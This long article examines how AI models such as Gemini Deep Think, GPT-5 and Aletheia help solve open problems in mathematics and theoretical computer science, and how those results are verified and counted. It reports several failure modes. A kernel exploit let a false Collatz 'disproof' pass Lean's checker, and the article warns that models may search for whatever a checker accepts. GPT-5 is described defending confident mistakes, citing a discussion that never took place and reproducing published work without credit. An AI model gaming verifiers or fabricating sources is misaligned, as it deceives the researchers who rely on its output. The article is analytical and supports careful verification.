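# Expert-directed and bulk AI research in mathematics and theoretical computer science

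## How an AI result is produced, checked and counted

Since 2025, large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, have helped solve problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that people had failed to solve, in some cases for decades. In expert-directed work, a specialist chooses the problem, steers the model through repeated exchanges and judges what it produces. Bulk output comes from running a model on many problems, sometimes thousands, with little or no guidance on each. How much trust a result deserves depends on what the people and the model each did, who checked the result and how many other attempts failed.

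An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has settled. The Collatz conjecture, still open in the summer of 2026, is a famous example. It concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. The conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved) is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A computer can test billions of starting numbers without settling the question, because infinitely many remain. Settling it takes either a proof, which derives the statement step by step from axioms and established theorems, or a counterexample.

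Counterexamples can be far easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which implies that polynomial maps of a certain kind never send two points to the same place. Anyone with the formula can put in two points and see that the outputs are the same. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that others had verified the counterexample by computer within a day.

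Theoretical computer science uses mathematics to study which tasks an algorithm can perform and how the time or memory it needs grows with the size of the input. Its results are theorems, so the same standards of proof apply as in mathematics. Researchers in both fields usually post a preprint, a manuscript they put online before journal referees have read it. AI results often reach the public as preprints, company announcements or code files, so a result being public is not evidence that anyone has checked it.

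### Five questions for every case

The word "autonomous" hides a lot. Five questions bring most of it out:

- Who chose the problem? Specialists tend to pick problems on which they can see some way in. A run over a database takes whatever the database holds.
- Who steered? In a one-prompt run the model gets the problem once and works without further human input. It may still work as an agent, going through many steps by itself with code, search or a proof checker. An expert who steers may propose a lemma (an intermediate result), kill a hopeless approach or point to a forgotten theorem.
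- Who filtered? A filter is any step, by a person or a machine, that rejects outputs before publication.
- Who checked? Referees, a second model or a proof checker may have gone through what the filter let past, or nobody may have.
- Who understands the result? Human understanding here means that at least one person can explain why the proof works and answer for it.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reject the two-way choice between "human" and "AI" in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey from the University of California, Los Angeles. They would also record who supplied definitions, who searched the earlier literature, who wrote the exposition and who takes responsibility for the final claim.

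Expert-directed work and bulk output are the two ends of a range. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on AI and mathematics, contrasted them in November 2026. It reported that Alpöge reached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, through repeated attempts with Claude in which his own expertise played a major part, while nearly all the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release came from a simple prompt. Plenty of work falls between the two. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model proposes constructions and a program scores them, so whoever writes the scoring program steers the search before it starts. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, together produced a computer-checked proof for one of Paul Erdős's open problems. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the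 Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) recounts how a human, Sothanaphan, then turned the code into an argument that mathematicians could read.

Even the ends of the range combine human decisions with autonomous work by AI. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes a top level of autonomy at which the agent plans and runs its own experiments. The researcher still brings intuitions and a list of failed strategies, and from time to time inspects the agent's report and changes the agent's priorities. In a bulk run, people assemble the problem list, write the prompt, set the budget and decide what to release.

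### How Lean checks a proof

Models write fluent proofs, but fluency is a poor guide to correctness. Moradifam warns that convincing arguments can contain subtle gaps, false references or invalid steps. A second model does not reliably catch these errors. Liu reports that three leading AI systems reviewed a number-theory manuscript over 12 rounds without finding an error, and that a dedicated checking agent, which Liu helped build, then found one. Human experts are more reliable but slow and scarce, which is why so many AI results now come with a proof in Lean.

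Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A user first writes the statement as code, say `2 + 2 ≠ 5`. The user or a model then supplies a proof, normally through tactics, which are commands that carry out pieces of reasoning. This simple statement needs only one tactic, `decide`, which computes whether the statement holds and, if it does, builds a proof term, a complete record of the derivation. Research proofs take thousands of tactics and use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, but they also produce proof terms. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes a minimal kernel that only checks these terms. Even if the tactics or the model that wrote them are unreliable, the kernel should reject any bad term they build.

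A formal proof that the checker has accepted guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, so it matters which axioms are used. Lean has three standard axioms, but a user can declare more, or can write `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof pass. Both are easily detected with a single command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

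The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to cheat. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel outside the sandbox, and accepts it only if it proves the theorem stated in the trusted file. Readers still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, Comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

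The kernel's code has failed. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. It exploited a missing check in the kernel that let a user prove any statement, even a false one. According to the release note for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the exploit worked even against Comparator. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the formal report, according to their postmortem, excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Later notes in the Lean Language Reference describe further kernel bugs, one of which also led nanoda to accept an invalid proof.

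Formal proof is still a strong check. The Collatz exploit needed code that bypassed Lean's normal front end, and beating two kernels took two separate bugs. But developers of proof checkers used to worry mainly about honest mistakes, whereas a capable model may search for anything the checker will accept, including an invalid proof. Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Running both seems an easy precaution for an important AI result.

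### What an accepted proof leaves open

The larger gap is between the code and the mathematics. No kernel can test whether the theorem stated in Lean matches the problem mathematicians posed, a property called statement match.

A small slip can make a Lean translation of a theorem wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 minus 5 is 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in code. A translator may also leave out a condition, or write conditions that contradict one another, so that the theorem holds trivially because nothing satisfies them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found defects of these kinds in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their audit raised 4,833 flags, and a computer could certify 398 of them as real faults.

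*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes how formal statements of research-level problems can fail to express the intended meaning. Its library held 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and contributors had by then corrected 291 statements with this fault. Reviewers with both Lean and subject expertise read every contribution. The team also runs automated provers across the library, since a suspiciously easy proof often means the statement is wrong. Sometimes the original problem is at fault. Erdős Problem 978, as printed, needed several extra conditions to make sense as a question. The Lean version of Problem 124 contained a condition that did not belong there, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the result still held.

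The best protection against mistranslating a problem is a formal statement that someone wrote and vetted before the solution existed. For the Jacobian counterexample, Firsching and colleagues report a formal proof that uses the statement already in their library. When the same party solves the problem and translates it, outsiders have to read the definitions themselves.

A formal proof does not establish that a result is new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. Its proof of Problem 397 was correct, but the problem was not open. Liu notes that it had already appeared on a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012. Subtler cases are harder to judge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment of existing methods that everyone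 had missed. They add that experts may need time to tell a new idea from repackaged work.

Proofs also need to be readable, an issue that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in July 2026. The essay version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), follows a result through five stages: its proof is generated, verified, explained, absorbed by other mathematicians, and finally worked into textbooks. AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs pile up before the later ones. The Erdős site already holds dozens of AI-written submissions. No expert is willing to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them admit that they are not qualified to judge. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear,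 expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even when Lean has accepted it. Mathematicians can disagree with this and accept such a theorem as true, and they probably will when it is important enough, but Lean's check doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true.

### Counting the attempts

Even if a theorem is correct, new and well explained, readers can infer little from it about how often the model succeeds. They also need the attempt count, which is the number of problems tried, including failures.

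Tao complained in the same lecture that most evidence on AI mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom divide this complaint into four weaknesses. People announce successes but not failures, so readers can't work out the success rate. They often leave out the computing bill and the number of tries. They rarely make clear how much guidance a mathematician gave, which outsiders can't judge without the prompts. And a solution may overlap with earlier literature in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness, that nobody compares different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when an ability first appeared and which models have it.

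Even counting the solved problems requires care. Adamczewski and Bloom reexamined an earlier project in which a proving agent resolved nine of 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. For one of the other three, the result depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open.

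A test avoids all of these weaknesses except overlap with the literature if it fixes the problems and the budget in advance, allows no human help and reports every outcome. Using open problems helps with overlap, since no complete solution exists to copy. FrontierMath Erdős follows this design, and the best of the five models it tested solved 2 of 68 conjectures. However, a test without human help can measure only the bulk end of the range. Jiang and colleagues note that a fair trial of expert-directed work would have to hold the task, the budget and the human's role constant. The records they survey contain no such comparison, and the evidence for expert-directed work is a set of cases chosen largely because they succeeded.

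### A worked example with invented numbers

The choice of problems and the quality of the filter interact strongly. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a checker, perhaps a second model reading prose proofs, accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones.

If a company runs its model once on each of 1,000 problems and the model is right on 5% of them, it produces 50 correct proofs and 950 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones would accept, on average, 47.5 of the correct proofs and 190 of the wrong ones. Only 20% of the 237.5 accepted proofs would be correct.

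Now an expert picks 1,000 problems on which the same model is right 40% of the time. (No expert would pick so many, but equal numbers make the comparison easier.) The checker accepts 380 of the 400 correct proofs and 120 of the 600 wrong ones, so 76% of the accepted proofs are correct. Neither the model nor the checker has changed. In general, if the model is right on a share $p$ of the problems and the checker accepts a share $a$ of correct proofs and $b$ of wrong ones, the correct share among accepted proofs is

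$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

When $p$ is small, nearly everything depends on $b$:

| Wrong proofs the checker accepts | Correct among accepted, model right on 5% | Correct among accepted, model right on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 1% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |

If the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, the expert's results are only slightly more reliable than those of a bulk run, and a bulk run becomes a sensible way to find theorems. This is the argument for pairing bulk runs with Lean. The expert still gets eight times as many correct proofs from the same number of attempts.

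With an unreliable checker, using more computing power for retries mostly raises the chance of accepting a wrong proof. Suppose a model tries ten times on a problem it cannot solve, and the checker's errors are independent. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong proofs, at least one gets through 89% of the time. If it accepts 0.1%, the figure is about 1%.

Even with a perfect kernel, an accepted proof may not solve the intended problem if the Lean statement is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 Lean statements in the bulk run contain a mistake that makes them trivially provable, and the model proves all 20. The kernel would correctly accept these proofs along with about 47 real solutions. Roughly three in ten accepted proofs would then answer the wrong question, and only someone who read the statements could tell which ones.

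## Google's Gemini and theoretical computer scientists working together

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, February 2026) is the main early record of expert-directed work in theoretical computer science. It collects first-hand accounts by specialists who took open problems to Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that explores several lines of proof at once before it answers. Its 36 authors came from Google Research and more than a dozen universities and institutes, and each specialist is responsible only for the correctness of their own section. Most of the specialists used an internal version of the model, with extra training on theorem proving and a long chain of automatic checks on its output. In Google's announcement of the work, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) counted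 18 research problems.

Many of the specialists brought problems they knew from their own research. Karthik C. S., of Rutgers University, had helped pose the Steiner tree conjecture described below. Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni, both at Google, had posed their problem in 2015. Simina Brânzei, of Purdue University and Google, had included her problem in a grant proposal, and a journal referee had also asked about it.

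The accounts openly describe what went wrong on the way to a result, including wrong constants, invented references and refusals, but contain much less about problems that led to no result. One footnote records that the model first tried a different open problem from a paper by Benjamin Przybocki and Bernardo Subercaseaux of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the attempt unpromising and moved the model to another problem. Woodruff and colleagues do not state how many attempts were made in their introduction, methods chapter or conclusion.

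### The Steiner tree conjecture

A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a given set of points, where the network may also pass through extra points. Suppose three towns are at the corners of a triangle with 1 km sides. Connecting them along two of the sides takes 2 km of road, but three roads that meet at a junction in the middle, called a Steiner point, need only about 1.73 km. For any fixed number of dimensions, known algorithms can find a network whose length is within any chosen margin, such as 1%, of the shortest in reasonable time. Computer scientists have long tried to rule out such algorithms for high dimensions.

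Karthik and several coauthors planned to do so by turning a graph (a set of vertices joined by edges) into points in space. Each vertex gets its own coordinate axis, and each edge becomes the point with a 1 on the axes of its two endpoints and a 0 on every other axis. The points for two edges are $\sqrt{2}$ apart if the edges share a vertex and 2 apart if they don't. In a star graph, every edge meets at one central vertex, so all the points are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle.

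The conjecture, which they named "Simplex is the Best for Graph Embeddings", was that among all graphs with the same number of edges, the star has the shortest Steiner tree. With three edges, the star's tree has length $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45, while a path's has length $1+\sqrt{3}$, about 2.73. Karthik's group had checked the conjecture by computer for up to ten edges.

The difficulty is in placing the Steiner points, or junctions. The star's points are as close together as the construction allows, which makes the task look easy, but matching one graph's points with the star's does not determine where the junctions should go. A theorem that Mojżesz Kirszbraun published in 1934 solves this problem. It states that if a map sends some points of a Euclidean space into another such space and never increases the distance between two of them, the map can be extended to the whole space without increasing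 any distance.

The proof then takes a few lines. Let $T$ be the shortest network for some graph with $m$ edges, and match that graph's points with the star's points in any order. Every pair in the graph is at least $\sqrt{2}$ apart and every pair in the star is exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the matching never increases a distance. Extend it to a map $\Phi$ of the whole space, and apply $\Phi$ to the junctions of $T$ as well. The result is a network that connects all the star's points, and no link in it has grown:

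$$\sum_{\{u,v\}\in T}\|\Phi(u)-\Phi(v)\| \;\le\; \sum_{\{u,v\}\in T}\|u-v\|.$$

The star's shortest network therefore costs no more than $T$.

Reaching this result took two models and human persistence. Karthik asked David Woodruff, of Google and Carnegie Mellon, to write a prompt for the internal model, with the group's paper as the only context. The model proposed two approaches and completed neither. The group had already tried the first, which reshapes a graph step by step into a star. The second used Kirszbraun's theorem, which Karthik had never connected with Steiner trees. Nobody had asked for an elementary proof, but the model dropped this approach because the theorem's proof is not elementary.

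Karthik then gave the same prompt to another model, Gemini Ultra, which declined to attempt the problem because it identified it as open. When Karthik removed the paper from the prompt, leaving only the statement and the definitions, the model attempted the problem. Its first argument was vague, and it filled in the gaps as Karthik pointed them out. It produced a rigorous proof only after Karthik pasted in a summary of the idea the internal model had abandoned and the reason for abandoning it.

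A model supplied the decisive theorem, but it was Karthik who judged it worth pursuing. Google's publicity simplifies this account. Luong and Mirrokni wrote that Gemini broke the deadlock "by thinking outside the box", but they left out that the first model had then returned to conventional thinking. The result is only a first step, since the conjecture was the simplest of several that Karthik's plan requires.

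### A conjecture refuted in one prompt

The second case needed almost no steering. In online submodular welfare maximization, items arrive one at a time in random order, and an algorithm must give each item to one of several agents before the next one arrives. "Submodular" means that returns diminish, so an item adds no more value to a bundle than it would to part of that bundle. The greedy algorithm gives each item to the agent who gains most from it. In 2015 Nitish Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam proved that this algorithm achieves at least 0.5052 of the best possible total value.

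They also conjectured an inequality that would have raised this figure to 0.567. It compares two ways of changing a random arrival order. An item can be moved to the end, or it can stay in place while a copy of it arrives at the end. The conjecture was that, summed over all items and averaged over all orders, the copies never add more value at the end than the moved originals do. This seems plausible, since one agent already owns the item and gains nothing from a copy.

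Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni gave the model their 2015 paper and asked it to improve the paper by finding an open question and solving it. They added a standard instruction to be rigorous. In a single response, as Woodruff and colleagues report, the model picked this conjecture and refuted it with three items, here called A, B and C, and two agents:

| Bundle | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
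|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10 |
| B | 10.1 | 7 |
| C | 10.1 | 11 |
| A and B | 15.2 | 17 |
| A and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| B and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 25.3 | 21 |

Suppose the items arrive in the order A, B, C. Greedy gives A to agent 1, who values it at 10.1 against agent 2's 10. B would add only 5.1 to agent 1's bundle, so it goes to agent 2 for 7. C goes to agent 1, where it adds 10.1 against 9. Now a copy of A would add 10 for agent 2, a copy of B would add 5.1 for agent 1, and a copy of C would add 9 for agent 2, which makes 24.1. Across all six orders these totals sum to 122.6. The moved originals add 5.1, 5.1 and 10.1 on average, so the copies win narrowly:

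$$\frac{122.6}{6}\approx 20.43 \;>\; 20.3 = 5.1+5.1+10.1.$$

The researchers checked the arithmetic and found nothing to correct, and any reader can repeat the check. The refutation rules out one way to show that greedy reaches 0.567, though greedy may still reach it. An ordinary computer search might also have found an example this small, so the fact that the conjecture stood for ten years is weak evidence that it was hard to refute.

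This case does not fit well with Woodruff and colleagues' conclusion that their successes "were not achieved autonomously". They acknowledge elsewhere that several came from a single prompt. Here the human contribution was to supply a paper with a good question and to know what an answer would mean. This was easy for the two people involved, who had asked the question themselves.

### Working methods

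Most of the other cases took many exchanges with the model. Researchers typically had it read a paper, broke the problem into lemmas, and pointed out each specific error. Brânzei, Ioannis Panageas and Dimitris Paparas worked this way on local search, where an algorithm looks for a vertex of a graph whose value is no higher than its neighbors' values. They wanted to know how many values the algorithm must look up on any given graph if it can do so only in a fixed number of rounds.

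The model quickly found a good two-round algorithm and then extended it to more rounds. It did badly on lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can do better. When asked to prove that a given graph needs many lookups, it kept designing its own difficult graph, which is much easier. The researchers got past this by reducing the problem to two rounds on a tree, stating explicitly that the graph was fixed, and attaching two earlier papers that showed how to do such proofs. The model then proved that a tree with $n$ vertices needs at least about $1.8\sqrt{n}$ lookups, and the researchers guided it from there to general graphs.

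A failed proof sometimes contained a useful idea, which a filter that accepted only complete proofs would have discarded. Przybocki and Subercaseaux were studying how to divide a graph into bicliques, blocks in which every vertex on one side connects to every vertex on the other, while keeping the total size of the blocks small. For a version that allows fractional blocks, they hoped to lower a constant in the best known bound to below ½. The model's proof was beyond repair, and at one point gave 0.31966 for a quantity that is actually 0.13933. But it contained the observation that a construction in the researchers' own paper works under a weaker condition than the one they had imposed. They used this to write their own proof for the constant 0.4999.

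Models are trained on text from many more fields than any one person has studied, and several of the best results came from applying a tool from another field. Euiwoong Lee, of the University of Michigan, was studying Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard algorithm places the nodes on a sphere and guarantees about 88% of the best possible cut. Lee wanted to prove that this guarantee can be improved whenever the sphere has a fixed number of dimensions, which researchers had proved only for two and three. Lee reduced the problem to a question in geometry and gave the model only that question.

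The model replaced the finite set of points with a continuous spread of mass over the sphere and answered the question with measure theory, which people who design such algorithms seldom use. Lee, who had last studied analysis as an undergraduate almost twenty years earlier, could not follow all of it. Lee asked for the reference behind each step, looked it up and pasted the exact theorem back into the conversation, until the model produced a version Lee could understand. The proof shows that some improvement exists in every fixed dimension, but not how large it is.

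The same broad knowledge of the literature does not ensure that a result is new. Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, asked the model to sharpen a 1998 bound on the number of perfect matchings (ways of pairing up all the vertices) in certain graphs. It did so using ideas from statistical physics and number theory. After the preprint appeared, the mathematician Leonid Gurvits pointed out that his own earlier work had already answered the question. Kawarabayashi added a remark that both human and model had missed it.

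Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. When asked to prove a false statement, the model often tried to fill the gaps with confident but vague arguments. Woodruff and colleagues therefore recommend asking it to "prove or refute" a claim, which Luong and Mirrokni call balanced prompting. But when Brânzei's group guessed that two-round search on certain highly connected graphs needs a number of lookups proportional to $n$, the model disproved the guess by finding an algorithm that does better.

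Having the model attack an argument takes more structure. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a preprint that claimed a major advance in cryptography: a SNARG built on a standard assumption that researchers expect to survive quantum computers. A SNARG is a very short certificate that lets a weak device check somebody else's long computation. Woodruff's group gave the preprint to a Google model with instructions in five steps:

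1. Write a review that looks only for errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticize that review, checking every derivation and looking for invented errors.
3. Revise it.
4. Criticize it again, covering the whole paper and its appendices.
5. Deliver a final version.

The final review found that the preprint's definition required two digests of a proof to agree for every choice of random numbers, while its construction made them agree only with high probability. An attacker could search for the rare choices that made them disagree and use them to certify a false statement. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the flaw was fatal and noted that the model's output also included less relevant complaints. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding, marked the gap in red in their preprint, and helped write the account of it.

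Asking Gemini to criticize its own proofs also helped. Researchers extending a theorem about networks of classifiers believed they had a correct proof, but asked Gemini to look for flaws anyway, and it found an error they had missed. Its suggested fix required an assumption they found unreasonable, so they changed the theorem's assumptions and had the model prove it again.

The researchers automated most of the process for one physics problem. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, and predicting the gravitational waves they emit requires a difficult integral. Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and Woodruff had the model propose a formula and write a Python program to evaluate it. Their system compared the output with a precise numerical value and sent any error message back to the model. It explored about 600 branches this way and cut more than 80% of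 them early.

Once the model had a solution, the researchers told it not to use that method again, and it eventually found six solutions. Three were mathematically correct but useless for large cases, because they subtract huge numbers that almost cancel. A larger model then checked the proofs, caught an algebra error, and simplified the best formula. This kind of loop filters results well when they can be compared against a number, but most theorems have no such number. Woodruff and colleagues left the obvious remedy, translating proofs into Lean, to future work.

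Lance Fortnow, of the Illinois Institute of Technology, took a looser approach and used Gemini 3 Pro, inside a programming tool, to write a whole paper about a theorem that Fortnow had never written up. This took eight prompts, not counting requests to compile. The model proved the main result without help, but it relied on an unproved claim in a corollary and fixed this after Fortnow pointed it out. Fortnow disclosed all of this in the paper and still reported that "it felt wrong, like I cheated somehow". If papers become this easy to write, referees will have far more to read, and the collection's conclusion warns of a coming crisis in peer review.

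### Checking papers before STOC 2026

Google had already tried the model as a reviewer on a larger scale. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) described a trial at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. Before the STOC 2026 deadline, authors could submit drafts for automatic review by a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each review summarized the paper's contributions and listed possible mistakes, often tied to particular lemmas, as well as typos. The reviews were private to the authors and did not replace the conference's referees.

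By the end of the trial, authors had opted in for more than 80% of the submitted papers. Over 100 participants answered a survey. Among those who agreed to publication, 97% found the feedback helpful, 97% would use the tool again, and 81% thought it had made their paper clearer or easier to read. One author reported "a critical bug... that made our proof entirely incorrect", and called it an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". The tool also produced false alarms and had trouble with complex notation and figures.

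The share of authors who opted in is impressive because it covers most of a demanding profession, not just the enthusiasts. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. Authors who got nothing useful may not have bothered to reply, and Cohen-Addad and Woodruff did not publish how many of the reported errors were real or how many real errors the tool missed. Still, reviewing suits an unreliable model well, because an expert can usually recognize a false alarm after spending some time on it, and a single correct warning can save a paper.

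### OpenAI's GPT-5 collection

OpenAI had published a similar collection in November 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) described work in mathematics, computer science, physics, astronomy, biology and materials science. The 14 authors, half of them at OpenAI, presented four new mathematical results, which they had checked themselves and called modest in scope. They also warned that GPT-5 "can confidently make mistakes" and "ardently defend them", and linked to many of the conversations so that readers could see how much guidance the model had received.

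Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI ran an unusually clean test using a recent preprint on gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The preprint examined how large the steps can be while ensuring that each brings no more improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that steps up to $1/L$ guarantee this, where $L$ measures how quickly the slope can change, and that steps above $1.75/L$ do not. The second version closed the gap by proving that all steps up to $1.75/L$ guarantee it.

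Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. In under 18 minutes it proved that $1.5/L$ is safe, using a different argument from the one in the second version. Bubeck estimated that most experts would have needed a few days. This was the first paper Bubeck had tried, so it is one of the few cases in either collection where the number of attempts is known.

Other tests show how much could depend on the expert. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, and after five minutes it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca opened a new conversation, posed an easier version of the problem, and then repeated the original question. This time the model found all the symmetries. Lupsasca knew the first reply was wrong because he had already derived the answer, but someone exploring an unknown equation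 might have believed it.

The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan contributed what the collection labels a cautionary tale. They asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. It repeatedly gave a wrong answer with faulty arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that never took place. When they objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof of a different bound. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. The model had apparently reproduced it without naming the source, though GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper when they later asked about the problem in a new conversation.

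Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, found GPT-5 useful for locating references, settling small subproblems and quickly explaining why an idea could not work. Its answers to vaguer questions tended to agree with Gowers's ideas and to include details that turned out to be wrong when checked. Gowers had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution, and compared the help to that of a knowledgeable research supervisor who has not done enough to be a joint author.

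The cosmic string integral appears in both collections and gives a rough measure of the pace of progress. The physicist Robert Scherrer had worked on it for about six months and solved only the even-numbered cases for square loops of string. GPT-5 Pro ran for hours on the odd cases without result. Scherrer stopped it and repeated the request with a reference to the earlier solution, and it found the large-number behavior in 40 minutes. By February 2026, the Gemini group had an exact formula, an infinite series, for loops of every angle.

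### The problem of selected successes

Both collections may make the models look more capable than they are. Employees of the companies that develop these models wrote much of both collections, and a company can run a hundred experiments and publish only the ten that worked.

The submodular counterexample, which fits in a small table, and the Steiner proof, which fits on a page, would be just as valid if Google had failed on a thousand other problems. Most of the longer results rest on checks by the people who obtained them. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposed a scale that ranks checking by a paper's authors or their collaborators below checking by an independent expert, and ranks formal proof highest. On that scale, the SNARG flaw has better support than most of the theorems reported with it. Referees were to examine many of the other results. Luong and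 Mirrokni wrote that about half of the results were aimed at strong conferences and that one had already been accepted.

The 18 problems don't establish the model's success rate, which could be as high as half of the problems experts bring it or as low as a twentieth. Even a full count of attempts would cover only problems that specialists had picked, often after doing much of the work themselves. Lee's question about variance, for example, was the last missing piece of an existing argument. Accounts of the work can also be selective. Karthik has a much larger role in the detailed account of the Steiner case than in the announcement.

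However, companies choosing results purely for effect would probably not have printed Gowers's verdict or the story of Alon's proof. And if the collections had mainly picked lucky successes, the models would probably have looked weaker as others used them. On at least one of the problems, the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, they looked stronger. The conjecture says that a single bit computed from a string of random bits can't carry more information about a noisy copy of the string than one of the original bits does. In *Progress on the Courtade-Kumar Conjecture*, Javanmard and Woodruff (2026) obtained partial results in January through "significant interaction" with a version of Deep Think.

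In September, *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* (2026) gave a full proof of the conjecture. According to its disclosure statement, AI systems generated the proof, including the detailed derivations, while the human authors gave high-level direction and feedback and reviewed the result. In February, Woodruff and colleagues had described the model as a "bright junior collaborator". That description fit most of their cases, but by September it was out of date for this conjecture.

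None of this shows how many attempts were made. At about the same time, another Google team did report that number for its agent Aletheia's work on 700 open Erdős problems.

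## Aletheia's attempt on 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Nobody had collected the questions in one place until Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, put a couple of hundred of them on a website in 2023. Bloom meant the list mainly for personal use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By October 17, 2026, it had grown to 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

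The list became a test bed for AI because it contains hundreds of short questions in fields where language models do relatively well. The questions also vary enormously in difficulty. Leading mathematicians have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others may never have been seriously attempted.

Each problem has its own page with a discussion thread and a status, but a problem marked "open" may already have a published solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote about the site in the GPT-5 collection by Bubeck and colleagues, used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved, and partial progress on ten more. According to the collection, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and found none. Bloom notes on the problem pages that the status reflects the site owner's current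 belief. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

### The run and its counts

From December 2 to 9, 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) highlights the failures as well as the successes, as Tao advised. A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), introduces the agent.

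Aletheia uses Gemini Deep Think and writes its proofs in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes its three parts: a generator that proposes a solution, a verifier that checks it, and a reviser that tries to repair it. The cycle can then repeat. The team chose ordinary language over Lean because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so the model could not have drawn on most known theorems. Many of the problems are also open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert would have had to interpret them even if the proofs had been written in Lean.

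The verifier passed 212 of the 700 responses. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates. Specialists examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. In the final tally, 12 of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to mark right or wrong. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were correct only under a reading that Erdős had not intended, and 13 answered the intended question.

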